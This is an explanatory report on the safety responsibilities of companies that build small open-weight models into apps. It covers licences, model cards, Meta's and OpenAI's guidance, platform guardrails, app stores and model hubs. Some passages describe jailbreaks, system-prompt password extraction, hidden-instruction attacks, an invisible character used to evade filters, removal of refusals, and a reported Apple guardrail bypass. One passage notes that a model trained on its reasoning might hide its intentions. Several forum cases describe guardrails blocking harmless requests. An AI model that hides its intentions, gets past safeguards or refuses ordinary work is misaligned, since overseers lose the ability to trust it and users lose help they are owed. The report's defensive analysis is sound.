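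| gpt-oss-20b: Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Unlawful use, under the policy | Licence and notices | As for Gemma 4 | As for Gemma 4; the policy sets no penalty | None |
| Small Qwen models under Apache 2.0, with a separate policy | Listed uses, under the policy | Licence and notices | As for Gemma 4; Alibaba holds deployers responsible | The policy allows warnings, account limits and legal action | None, but the policy opposes bypassing safeguards and requires human review of high-risk decisions |
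| Phi-4-mini: MIT | None | Copyright and permission notice | No warranty or liability | No termination clause | None |
| Muse Glimmer: Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | Licence and notices | As for Gemma 4 | As for Gemma 4 | None in the licence |

### The clauses closest to a safety duty

The Llama policy comes closest to protecting refusals. Meta's *USE POLICY* for Llama 3.2 forbids anyone to "intentionally circumvent or remove" safety measures, or to help someone else do so. Whoever removes a Llama model's refusals and uploads the result as "abliterated" probably breaches this rule. The homework company would not breach it if fine-tuning the model on school exercises accidentally weakened its refusals. Meta expressly allows integrators to fine-tune Llama for languages it does not officially support, as long as they follow the licence and the policy, so fine-tuning is not a breach in itself.

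Meta and Google also forbid integrators to *allow others* to use the model for the listed purposes. This does not seem to create a duty to filter. A developer could argue that an app without any filter allows its users to do everything on the list, but neither policy sets a standard for how much an integrator must do to stop its users, and a company that bans the same uses in its own terms can reply that it did not allow those uses.

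Alibaba's policy comes closest to requiring an output check. Section 2.2 requires a qualified professional to review outputs before anyone finalizes or shares a high-risk decision in areas such as health, law and finance. An app that helps a nurse draft notes could meet this rule, but an offline app that gives patients medical advice directly could not. The rule would not normally apply to homework.

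Cooley notes that a company running its own copy of a model is responsible for monitoring and for safeguards against inappropriate content, often without any indemnity from the developer. Some developers mention the need for safeguards in a model card instead of the licence. The card for one of the models that Klyman lists as having no use policy in 2024 advised against human-facing use without further guardrails. The permissive licences in his list do not include this advice as a condition.

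### Whether the policies bind an integrator

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of these restrictions. When they wrote *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), people regularly broke such terms, but no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction. Companies had only suspended some accounts.

One difficulty is that a contract needs agreement. US courts usually enforce terms that a person accepts by clicking a button, but are more reluctant when the terms merely declare that use counts as acceptance. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an appeals court refused to hold people to the terms for some free software because they appeared below the download button. Google's *Gemma Model Card* for the first Gemma models included a button marked "Acknowledge license", which is good evidence of agreement, while OpenAI and Alibaba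 rely on use alone.

A company that downloads a converted file from somebody else's page may never see OpenAI's usage policy. *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, an edit by Kenan023214, removed the policy file from another repository. Apache 2.0 does not clearly forbid this. Section 4 protects the licence, attribution notices and a file called NOTICE, but even the contents of NOTICE do not modify the licence.

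Another problem is that licences get much of their force from copyright law, which prohibits copying a protected work without permission, and model weights may not be protected. Henderson and Lemley think weights are largely not copyrightable, because US copyright protects human authorship and weights are produced by an automated training process. If they are right, nobody needs permission to copy the weights, and the developer has to rely mainly on contract law, which generally binds only those who agreed. Meta might then have a claim against a converter who clicked "I Accept" but none against the homework company that got its file from the converter. Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law may override contract claims that would recreate copyright where none exists.

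Section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives everyone irrevocable permission without limiting the purpose, so a developer that publishes a policy beside the licence must also explain how a separate page takes part of that permission back. OpenAI can point out that it announced the licence and the policy together. An integrator can reply that the licence text doesn't mention a policy, and courts tend to read unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them. This matters little for gpt-oss, because integrators have to obey the law anyway. For Qwen, it could decide whether the homework company owes Alibaba a duty to get parental consent.

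The case for enforceability is stronger for Llama and the older Gemma models, since their licences include the use policies. Older decisions also give it some support. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought telephone listings on a disc and resold access to them, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. The appeals court enforced the licence even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another appeals court held that someone who ignored the conditions of an open-source licence for model-railway software could be liable for copyright infringement. A developer could rely on ProCD even if copyright does not protect weights, but only against someone who had notice of the terms, and could rely on Jacobsen only if copyright does protect them.

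Terms can also influence behaviour without a lawsuit. A developer can ask a model hub to remove a copy, and a large company's lawyers would usually rather follow a term that may be unenforceable than test it in court. Meta and OpenAI invite people to report violations, though an offline app gives outsiders little to report. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that developers lose a tool against misuse if the terms can't be enforced, but would rather have legislators than private companies decide which uses of AI to forbid.

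Even if the Llama licence were more strongly enforced, the company behind the homework helper would not have to add a filter. It could comply with every term while sending the pupil's question straight to the model and returning the reply unchecked.

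## What model cards and responsible-use guides ask integrators to do

The licences leave an integrator free to ship a model without any filter. Developers ask for much more in their model cards and responsible-use guides. Meta, for example, recommends that integrators check all of a model's inputs and outputs, and OpenAI warns that some will need to add their own safeguards. Nearly all of this is advice, and many cards contain too little safety information for an integrator to judge how much work remains.

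### Safety information in 500 model cards

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. The researchers searched each model's card for safety-related words, grouped by the US standards agency NIST's risk categories for generative AI. They also recorded whether each model came with an acceptable use policy and a licence.

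Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a card, 85.0% stated a licence, and only 21.2% had a use policy. 75.2% had what the researchers call safety-specific fields, although this information was often hard to find within a general description of the model.

That last figure excludes Alibaba's policy for Qwen, which Chae and colleagues did not count because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would have raised the total to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right, since a company that read only the card and the licence would not learn that the policy exists.

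The number of safety words depended mostly on who had made the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained many, and cards for Qwen contained few. Popularity made almost no difference. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words a card contained. You might expect a widely used model to have a better card, because more integrators would ask for one, but either they don't ask or developers don't respond. The homework company therefore can't treat a high download count as a sign of good documentation. (The study covers only very popular models, so it can't show whether they have better cards than obscure ones.)

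Keyword counts are a crude measure of documentation. A developer that reports how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) worked on its model may score no higher than one that merely warns of harmful output. Some words may also appear for unrelated reasons. At least one word from the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers appeared in the documentation of 256 models, compared with 183 for harmful bias. It would be surprising if more than half of these models had cards that discuss such weapons, so some of the matches may be ordinary scientific vocabulary. A count also can't show whether a statement is true or whether any integrator acted on it.

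The researchers report that the safety sections of model cards often consist of broad disclaimers, without describing test methods, observed failures or the conditions that make a model less safe, such as role-play or pressure over several messages. Developers also rarely disclose in any standard way whether a model was trained on another model's outputs, so an integrator can't tell whether its style of refusing came from its own developer or from another system.

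Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would cover a model's origins, the systems that shaped its behaviour and its known failures under realistic misuse. They answer the objection that compulsory notices seldom help consumers by saying that people who read model cards have more technical skill. This reply is less convincing when the readers are two people selling a homework app than when they work for a large software company. Chae and colleagues also acknowledge that developers have an incentive to describe their own models favourably, and that models running on devices may need an adapted version of the framework.

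Even a good model card can get separated from its model as people modify the model and upload it again. The researchers call this documentation decay. If a stranger converts a model to run on phones, a company that downloads that version may find only the parts of the original card that the stranger chose to copy.

### Why OpenAI calls the gpt-oss document a model card

OpenAI usually publishes a system card with a major release, covering the model and the protections around it. It says it used the term "model card" for gpt-oss because many different people will build the models into systems they create and maintain. OpenAI trained the models to follow its safety policies by default, but expects those people to decide for themselves how to keep their systems safe.

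OpenAI adds that in some contexts developers will need extra safeguards to match the system-level protections in its own products and API. It doesn't fully list those protections, but it gives some specific advice elsewhere in the card.

OpenAI says developers should not show users the chain of thought that a gpt-oss model writes before it answers, unless they filter, moderate or summarize it first. This text can contain invented facts or language that breaks OpenAI's policies, because OpenAI deliberately did not train it to look acceptable. A model trained that way might learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. The developer of a homework app might easily make the mistake of showing the raw text, since the app is meant to show pupils how to work something out.

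OpenAI also warns that developers may be less able to stop jailbreaks through the system prompt with its gpt-oss models than OpenAI is with o4-mini, one of its hosted models at the time. It tested whether a user's message could override the system prompt, for example by getting the model to reveal a password it had been told to protect, and both gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini. OpenAI suggests fine-tuning the model against the jailbreaks a developer encounters, but a small company is more likely to have written a system prompt than to have the data and skills for fine-tuning.

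### What the developers tested

OpenAI ran its main refusal tests on both sizes of gpt-oss. One test used requests for content that OpenAI forbids, including a harder set of conversations that resemble real use. Another used harmful requests with known jailbreaks inserted. Both models did about as well as o4-mini overall, but the 20-billion-parameter version did worse on violent and illicit requests in the harder set.

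The smaller model was also much less reliable on facts. Without web access, it got 6.7% of questions right and 91.4% wrong on SimpleQA, a difficult factual test. The larger model got 16.8% right and 78.2% wrong. Pupils mostly ask easier questions, but an offline app also lacks web access, and a refusal test would not reveal this weakness.

OpenAI tested malicious fine-tuning only on the 120-billion-parameter model. This makes sense if the aim is to find the worst an attacker could achieve, because the larger model is more capable. But it doesn't help an integrator estimate how much fine-tuning the smaller model on a few thousand school exercises would weaken its refusals.

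Quantization is less of a problem for gpt-oss than for most models. OpenAI did the later stages of training with most of the weights already stored at 4.25 bits each, so integrators download the model in the form OpenAI trained. The smaller version takes up 12.8 gibibytes and can run with 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop but not on most phones. If someone compresses it further, OpenAI's results may no longer apply.

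Meta published Llama 3.2 with phones in mind, and its *Llama 3.2 1B* card says people can adapt quantized models for devices with limited computing power. The card acknowledges that a system built on a small model will balance safety and helpfulness differently from one built on a large model, and says developers should make sure theirs is safe enough for its purpose. For some of the most serious dangers, including help with cyberattacks, Meta relied on tests of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, reasoning that the small models are less capable. That is a reasonable way to judge how much harm a small model could do if it tried to help, but it is little evidence that the model will refuse, because a less capable model can also be easier to talk into answering.

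Microsoft's *Llama 3.2 3B* page, which repeats the relevant part of the model card, lists chat assistants and mobile writing assistants among the intended uses but puts use in unsupported languages out of scope. A homework helper that works in English would be within scope. If a pupil switched to Polish, the app would be out of scope, though the model would probably still reply.

Meta tested the somewhat larger Muse Glimmer for refusal of harmful requests, privacy and resistance to hidden instructions in the material it reads. The model card gives figures for privacy and hidden instructions, but no refusal rate. Attacks on the model's use of tools succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and 40.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. Meta describes evaluating the model together with filters on its inputs and outputs, so an app without those filters could perform worse.

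Meta also tested two 4-bit quantized versions of Muse Glimmer on 15 common benchmarks and found that average accuracy fell by 0.2% in one and 1.0% in the other. These benchmarks measure ability, and a model could keep its mathematics score while refusing fewer harmful requests. The chat template in Meta's first conversions could also leave two conflicting instructions about reasoning in the prompt. Meta corrected the template and asked anyone with the earlier files to download them again.

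For the homework company, the most important passage in the Muse Glimmer card is about age. Meta does not intend people under 18 to download or use the model. If a company builds it into a system that minors may use, Meta holds that company responsible for fully assessing the risks, reducing them appropriately and obeying the law. Meta also "strongly" recommends additional guardrails and tells developers to do their own safety testing. NVIDIA, which offers a trial of the model, says on its page that it neither owns nor developed Muse Glimmer and refers readers to Meta's card.

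Google, by contrast, tested the Gemma 4 models without safety filters, according to a third-party summary of the model card. It found fewer policy violations than with Gemma 3 at every size, and few unjustified refusals. Testing without filters is more informative for an integrator, because the weights arrive without them. But the homework company still couldn't work out from a comparison with Gemma 3 how many harmful requests in a hundred get through. Google's official card is far more precise about ability. The smallest Gemma 4 scores 60.0% on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 31-billion-parameter version scores 85.2%.

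In its card for Phi-4-mini, Microsoft describes simulated hostile conversations and attacks by a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave. It advises developers to assess the model's outputs in their own setting and to use a safety classifier or another suitable solution. The cards for small Qwen3 models mainly cover benchmarks, installation and settings, which fits the low keyword counts that Chae and colleagues found. An integrator who chooses Qwen therefore starts with less information about refusals than one who chooses gpt-oss.

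### Meta's guides and its system-level approach

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (July 2024 edition, for Llama 3.1) gives the most detailed advice. It treats the model as one part of a larger system that also includes input and output filters and the product's own features. Meta argues that some safety measures can damage a model if a developer applies them too early, and that integrators can handle some risks better at a later stage. It wants integrators to be "in the driver seat". This position is close to the end-to-end argument, and both depend on the competence of whoever builds the application.

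The first stage is to choose a use and write a content policy, which sets out what the app will and won't discuss. Meta tells integrators to consider local law and their audience's needs, including whether an experience suits the users' age. It leaves them to decide how strict to make the model, and explains why no setting is perfect. A model that refuses to explain how a Ponzi scheme works may frustrate an honest student, and a model that is stricter about scams is more likely to refuse someone who wants to protect themselves from identity theft.

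In the second stage, fine-tuning, the integrator prepares data that represents its users, trains the model, and tests it on its task and against safety benchmarks. A red team should include experts in the relevant risks and people from varied backgrounds, and testing should continue at regular intervals.

Meta describes fine-tuning as adding further layers of safety, which can be true when the new data include good replies to harmful requests. But fine-tuning on ordinary school exercises can weaken refusals, and a company that relied on Meta's description might not expect this. Following the advice to test the finished model should reveal the problem, if the company tests for refusals as well as correct answers.

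The third stage deals with filters. Meta warns that without them even an advanced model can be manipulated. An integrator can block certain prompts, answer them with a fixed message or add instructions to them. For outputs, a blocklist of phrases is simple but may stop legitimate medical answers. A classifier that judges meaning works better but takes more effort to build. Filters should cover every language people use where the product is available. Meta then wants integrators to retest the whole app, because a change to the prompt can cause new problems.

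Input normalization hardly appears. Meta comes closest when it says that model inputs "must be well-formatted" for input safeguards to be effective, but its guide doesn't explain what this means or how to do it. The guide mentions handling special characters only as part of preparing training data. A company could follow the advice on filters carefully and still let through the word "ammonia" with an invisible character in the middle.

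In the last stage, the integrator tells users about the system's limits and gives them a way to report bad answers. Meta advises against claiming or implying that an AI agent is human. It also wants product developers to track how often users report outputs and to review the reports and a selection of other outputs by hand.

Meta updated this advice for smaller models and then for newer ones. The September 2024 edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide*, written for Llama 3.2, warns that not every use is appropriate for the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models and refers readers to the model card for the intended uses. Meta's *Developer Use Guide*, which accompanies Llama 4, adds advice on agents and on models that reason at length. Meta's separate *Llama Protections* page recommends that integrators thoroughly check and filter all inputs and outputs according to their own content guidelines,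 and says that no single guardrail can prevent every risk.

A few instructions use "must" instead of "should." In the July edition, Meta says developers must ensure that a model fully supports any language they use it in, for both performance and safety, and that new uses must be evaluated for risk. Elsewhere, Meta "expects" developers to add safeguards for any outside tools they connect to the model, and holds them ultimately responsible for measures against malicious code.

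Meta could not easily enforce its responsible-use guide, which is not part of the Llama licence and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Meta says companies should decide whether to adopt the guide's practices based on local law and their own legal and risk procedures. The guide uses "must" for the steps Meta thinks matter most, but skipping them does not in itself break the licence.

### Guidance from Google and OpenAI

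Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit follows roughly the same order as Meta's guide. It covers designing an application and its rules, aligning the model with those rules through prompts and tuning, evaluating the result, and adding safeguards. Google points integrators to ready-made classifiers for filtering or shows them how to train their own. It also offers ShieldGemma, a family of guard models built on Gemma, with original text versions starting at 2 billion parameters. The toolkit gives integrators ways to adjust the model's refusal behaviour, so they again have to check whether the adjustment worked.

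OpenAI's advice on gpt-oss is less step-by-step, but it says that using harmony, the chat format it trained the models on, is critical to getting their best performance. Harmony ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. It also marks private reasoning separately from the answer, and integrators should remove old reasoning from later turns of a conversation. These instructions don't help with odd characters inside a message, because they concern the structure around it.

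OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model for filtering content, in October 2025. An integrator writes a content policy in ordinary language, and the model checks whether a piece of text breaks it. The homework company could write a rule that allows explanations of dangerous reactions but not instructions for causing them, and could change the rule without retraining the model. But the smaller version is the same size as gpt-oss-20b, so it would have to run on a server or a powerful computer, and the homework helper works offline on a phone.

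### The homework helper under Meta's guide

Suppose the homework company uses the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and decides to follow Meta's guide in full. The table lists the main tasks, the help Meta provides and the work left to the company.

| Task | Help from Meta | Work left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the model suits the app | Intended uses in the model card, and a warning about small models | Decide whether it explains schoolwork well enough |
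| Write a content policy | A standard list of harms | Set rules for ages 11 to 14 and check local law |
| Prepare the input | A statement that inputs must be well-formatted | Choose and test a method of normalization |
| Filter questions | Llama Guard and Prompt Guard | Match the filters to the policy and measure false alarms |
| Filter answers | Llama Guard, and advice on blocklists and classifiers | Decide what the pupil sees when the filter blocks an answer |
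| Fine-tune the model | Instructions, code and public benchmarks | Collect suitable data, then test refusals again |
| Attack the finished app | Advice on who should take part | Find testers and repeat the exercise after changes |
| Handle other languages | A list of supported languages | Block the rest, or train and test the model for them |
| Inform users and collect reports | Advice on notices and feedback | Build the screens and read the reports |

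Writing a content policy, for example, still takes a lot of judgement. Meta's *Developer use guide resources* refers integrators to a list of 13 areas of harm from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. The list includes self-harm, sexual content and chemical weapons. It doesn't settle whether a twelve-year-old should learn exactly what happens when you mix bleach and ammonia, or whether the app should write a pupil's essay. The company that makes the app has to answer such questions itself, preferably with a teacher's help.

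Meta asks the company to track the rate of complaints and read a sample of the model's answers, which is awkward when the app works offline. A button could let a pupil send a single bad answer the next time the phone connects, but collecting ordinary conversations would take away much of the app's privacy.

Testing would probably take integrators the most time. Fine-tuning or quantizing the model, changing the system prompt, or adjusting a filter can each alter the app's behaviour, so one round of tests before launch isn't enough. If someone else converts the fine-tuned model to 4 bits, the integrator needs to test the converted model too.

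### Whether the guides supply the means

A critic could object that such guides mainly protect the developer. If something goes wrong, the developer can point to a page where it recommended filters and red teams, even though it knew many integrators had neither the money nor the skill for them.

Meta gives integrators free tools for filtering. Llama Guard moderates content, Prompt Guard detects attacks and Code Shield catches insecure code. Llama Guard 4, a later addition, handles images as well as text. Meta also publishes worked examples, including notebooks for tuning Llama Guard on an integrator's own data.

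*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov et al., 2024) describes a 440-megabyte guard model that runs on the processor of an ordinary Android phone. The homework helper's model already takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, so adding the guard model would increase the download by almost a third. Some users would notice the larger download, but the company could hardly claim that it was impossible to do what Meta asked.

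Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is smaller still, with versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters. It labels text as benign or malicious. Meta offers it to reduce the risk of attacks, and recommends fine-tuning it on the app's own data for the best results. It accepts at most 512 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), so the homework company would have to split a long pasted essay into pieces and check each one. Meta expects developers who work only in English and have little computing power to prefer the smaller version, although it stops slightly fewer attacks.

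Prompt Guard also addresses only part of the company's problem, because it checks for attempts to override the model's instructions, and a curious pupil may ask a dangerous question openly. For such questions, the company would need Llama Guard or a similar tool, with rules the company sets for the age group.

The objection is much stronger for normalization. Meta says inputs must be in good order but doesn't supply a tool for this with its guard models, and OpenAI's format has a different purpose. A competent programmer could add a basic cleaning step in an afternoon, but someone who reads only the guides may never realize it is necessary.

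It is also fairly strong for testing. Public benchmarks are free to download, but they don't contain the questions that pupils ask, and a small company can't easily assemble a varied group of experts to attack its app. Developers can reply that they can't write tests for every product. That is true of tests for a particular age group or school subject, but it is a weaker excuse for not testing the general refusals that almost every app depends on. Meta already measures how much accuracy its quantized versions of Muse Glimmer lose. If it also ran its refusal tests on those files and on its phone-sized models, and published the rates, thousands of integrators would not each have to repeat the work.

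## What operating systems, app stores and model hubs check

An integrator that follows Meta's guide has to find a filter, adapt it to the app and keep it working. Integrators can avoid part of this work by using a model from Apple, Google or Microsoft. Each company supplies a small language model with its operating system or browser, runs filters around it, and lets other companies' apps send it prompts.

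These built-in models all have closed weights. The files are on the user's device, but the companies don't offer them for anyone to download, alter and redistribute. The models are still a useful comparison with open ones because one company controls both the model and the filter and can change them without waiting for the app's maker.

### Apple's built-in model

Apple opened its model to other companies' apps in 2025 through a set of programming tools called the Foundation Models framework. The model has around 3 billion parameters, like the one in the homework helper. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app makers, explains that filters called guardrails check everything that goes into the model, including the app's own instructions, and everything that comes out.

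When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error instead of an answer, and the integrator has to decide what the user sees. Apple suggests ignoring the error if the user hadn't asked for anything, and otherwise explaining that the app can't process the request. An app may also receive a refusal, which comes from the model rather than the guardrail.

The integrator can loosen the filter, but only for some purposes. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone who appears to work for Apple recommended a permissive setting to "turn the guardrails off" when an app summarizes material such as news articles, but warned that the model might still refuse. The setting applies only to plain text. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the maker of a snooker app says the default filter blocked questions about the player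 Judd Trump. With the permissive setting, the model answered in ordinary sentences, but the filter still blocked the app's request for the same facts as a structured player card.

Apple tells integrators that they remain responsible for the experience in their apps. It advises them to write safety instructions, keep users' text out of those instructions, and test the app with prompts likely to cause trouble. For problems specific to one app, they can add a list of blocked words or train a classifier. Apple also advises against relying on the model for facts or arithmetic, which would be a serious drawback in a homework helper even with a good filter.

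Many of the complaints on the forum are about harmless requests being blocked. One person building a camping assistant reported that the guardrails blocked more than half of the prompts, including some about purifying water. Another found that the model in one test version of the system would not name the capital of France but would answer the same question about Gondor, a fictional country. The next test version fixed that.

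*Improved Guardrails Error Handling* describes a more worrying case, in which an app maker wanted the model to judge when a user in deep distress needed information about crisis support. The guardrails often blocked the conversation, and the app then got no judgement and didn't show the information. The homework helper could have the same problem, because its instructions tell the model to point a distressed pupil to an adult. It could show a helpline number after every guardrail error, but the first app's maker asked for more specific errors, which suggests that an app can't tell from the current ones whether a pupil wrote about self-harm or a snooker player.

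### Gemini Nano on Android

Android's equivalent is AICore, a system service that runs Google's Gemini Nano model. Google (2026) says the model was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026. Apps use the model through programming interfaces in ML Kit, Google's machine-learning toolkit.

According to Zhang and Couque's *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (2024), Google trains the model with safety in mind and includes safety data where appropriate when it adapts the model to a particular app. AICore then filters both the prompt and the result before the app receives anything. Google's current guide for app makers, *Gemini Nano*, still describes this filtering.

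Google's *GenAiException.ErrorCode* lists three errors that an app can receive from these checks. One means that the request failed a policy check, another that the model couldn't respond because the request failed one, and the third that the response failed. If an app displays text while the model is still generating it, either of the last two errors can interrupt an answer partway through. Google suggests removing the whole answer from the screen when this happens. An integrator that overlooks this advice could leave a child reading the start of an answer that the filter rejected.

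Google gives integrators less control over the filter than Apple does. The optional settings in Google's *Get started with Prompt API* control things such as randomness and response length, but none changes the safety filters, and the terms of service forbid attempts to bypass them. Yet Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their software and their users' experience. This fits badly with Buytaert's rule that responsibility should follow control, since integrators can't inspect or adjust the filter. Sole responsibility makes more sense for the parts of the app that integrators control, such as the prompt, the audience and the interface.

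The homework company could not use Gemini Nano in this way. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) exclude apps directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. They also prohibit medical advice and use in clinical practice, so an app for nurses might be excluded too.

The company could instead use a close relative of the same model. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, call Google's open Gemma 4 models the foundation of the next Gemini Nano. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), the faster version of Gemini Nano 4 is based on the small Gemma 4 E2B and the more capable one on E4B. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence has no age rule, so the homework company may put Gemma 4 E2B in its app with no filter, even though Google's terms bar it from using Gemini Nano,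 which comes with one. Google may have good reasons for keeping a general-purpose model out of children's apps, and some companies will probably give up on the idea. But a company that goes ahead anyway does so without Google's filter, which children need more than most users.

### Chrome and Windows

Chrome also supplies Gemini Nano to websites and browser extensions. Google asks their developers to follow its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Under the draft web standards for these features, a browser can withhold output detected as harmful and return an error called NotReadableError to the page. The drafts leave the choice of filter to the browser and give the page no setting to loosen it.

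Microsoft gives integrators more control over filtering. Its Windows AI interfaces let apps on suitable PCs use Phi Silica, a relative of the open Phi models. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, the default filters check prompts and responses for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. Integrators can set how severe content must be before it is blocked, and the app receives a status showing whether the prompt or the response was blocked. A history app and a homework helper could therefore set different limits for violence, but neither could add a new category, such as one for essays that pupils should write themselves.

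### An app that carries its own weights

An app that brings its own model doesn't automatically get this filtering. On Android, the filters are part of Google's AICore, and an app with its own weights and runtime, like the homework helper, never sends its text there, even if the phone has the filters installed.

The position on Apple's devices became less clear in June 2026, when Apple opened its Foundation Models framework to almost any model. Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026) shows how an app can ship its own model or name one from a community collection on Hugging Face, then call it with the same commands it would use for Apple's model. Apple has also announced that it will release the framework's core code as open source, but this won't include the weights of Apple's own model.

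Apple's guardrails probably don't apply to these other models. In Apple's change log, *Foundation Models updates*, the guardrails and the permissive setting both belong to the system's own language model. The talk on outside models mentions no Apple filter on their inputs or outputs, but it says that whoever connects a model to the framework should report refusals through the standard errors.

An integrator can easily lose a safety filter without noticing when switching models. They might build the homework helper on Apple's model, handle guardrail errors correctly, and then switch to an open model that explains fractions better. Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) says that after such a switch "everything downstream stays the same." The app's code for handling a blocked answer would stay the same, but there might no longer be a filter to block anything. The integrator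 should test for this by sending a prompt that Apple's filter used to reject.

| Model the app uses | Filters by default | Can the integrator loosen them? | What the app receives after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's built-in model | Input and output | Yes, for plain-text output | A guardrail error |
| Gemini Nano through ML Kit | Input and output | Google lists no setting for it | One of three policy errors |
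| Gemini Nano in Chrome | The browser can filter output | No setting for the page | An error |
| Phi Silica on Windows | Input and output | Yes, by severity and type of content | A status showing what was blocked |
| Open weights inside the app | None from the operating system | The integrator decides whether to have any | Whatever the integrator builds |

### What a central fix can do

According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*, researchers at RSAC, which runs a large security conference, reported in April 2026 that Apple's built-in filters had failed in 76 of 100 trials. The researchers said they had notified Apple in October 2025 and that Apple had issued a fix in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

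Users got that fix by installing the system update, without app makers having to release anything. It covered every app on the device that used Apple's model, even if the company behind the app had closed. If the apps had contained open models instead, every integrator would have had to make its own repair. But the central fix still took months, and it doesn't protect phones whose owners don't install it.

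A central change also affects apps that were working well. In the same 26.4 release, Apple adjusted the guardrails to block harmless content less often and replaced the model with a newer one. An integrator can't accept one change without the other. Apple tells integrators to test their prompts against each new version, because the model changes when the user updates the phone, whether or not the integrator is ready.

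In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, an app maker reported that an app already in the store had begun to fail with guardrail errors around the time of iOS 26.5. Apple did not confirm a cause. *Foundation Models*, a thread about a health app, reports that in the test version of iOS 27 the model itself began refusing prompts that the filter allowed. The maker of a journaling app replied that their app still worked perfectly on devices with iOS 26.

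An integrator that uses Gemini Nano on Android also has to support several versions of the model at once. Google lists the Galaxy Z Fold7 with the second version, the Pixel 10 with the third and the Pixel 11 with the fourth. The app can check which version a phone has, but it can't replace that version with the one the integrator tested. A company that bundles open weights at least knows that every customer with the same release of the app has the same model.

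A platform may be able to fix a model centrally without being able to monitor its use as an online service can. AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers after processing them, which protects users' privacy but means Google has no stored conversations to search after a failure. Apple asks integrators to report safety problems. If pupils find a way around a filter and nobody reports it, the platform may have no reason to look for it.

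A shared filter also has to serve apps for both children and adults, so Apple leaves it to each integrator to keep out questions that are inappropriate for its audience.

### App stores

The stores' rules apply whether an app uses a built-in model or its own. Google Play's policy on AI-generated content, which dates from early 2024, makes developers responsible for keeping prohibited material out of what their apps generate. Users must be able to report offensive output without leaving the app, and developers should use those reports to improve their filtering.

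This gives the homework company another reason to build a report button. The policy doesn't require a filter or a refusal rate, and it applies equally to a model that Google filters and an altered one from a hub.

Apple's App Review Guidelines deal with AI output mainly through general rules on objectionable content and apps for children. Their most explicit rule about AI, added in November 2025, requires an app to tell users and get permission before it shares personal data with another company's AI. The offline homework helper shares no data, so this rule doesn't apply to it. Apple also told developers in 2025 to account for chatbots when answering the questions that determine an app's age rating. The rating therefore depends partly on the developer's own estimate of how often its model will produce something unsuitable.

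The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Apple had held up an update to BlueMail, an email app that used OpenAI's technology to draft messages, because children might see inappropriate text. Apple asked for a minimum age of 17 or a content filter, and approved the update after the developer gave assurances about its moderation. This shows that a store can demand a filter, but it is much weaker evidence that the store checks whether the filter works.

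A reviewer would have difficulty finding rare harmful answers by trying the app. Suppose the homework helper gives a harmful answer to one in every 200 risky questions. A reviewer who asks 20 such questions has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a few thousand pupils will find the harmful answers fairly quickly. The store can then stop offering the app, but copies already installed will normally keep working.

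### Model hubs

A model hub has a harder job than an app store because it has to judge a model before anyone has given it a particular use. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, is an early account of hubs as regulators and covers Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image-generating models. They argue that AI systems are among the most difficult things a platform has had to moderate, because a model can contain content and is also an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge an illegal photograph by looking at it, but has to run a model to see what it produces, and the output depends on the prompt.

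Gorwa and Veale describe four types of industry response: licences, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation, and open discussion of the rules. They consider all four important but limited, which fairly describes how Hugging Face handles small language models.

People who restrict access to a model on Hugging Face usually do it by gating. They can require others to log in, share contact details and accept conditions before downloading the model. Meta has used this for Llama. A gate helps a developer show that someone agreed to a licence, which matters because it is unclear whether use policies bind anyone. But the gate applies to only one page, so someone who passes through it can convert the model and upload the result to a page without a gate. The homework company may well download it from there.

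Hugging Face also bans some content and can disable a model. In June 2022 it restricted and then blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board. People who already had the file could keep using it. The site's automatic scans look for malware, dangerous code in model files and accidentally uploaded passwords. An integrator can use these scans to judge whether a file is probably safe to open, but they don't test the model's answers, such as whether it will explain to a child how to make a poisonous gas.

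Hugging Face passed 1 million public models in September 2024 and now has more than 3 million, so people can examine only a tiny share of them by hand. Another hub, Civitai, banned models that imitate real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The pressure worked because Civitai needed to take card payments. It would have much less effect on someone who gives away a small text model for free.

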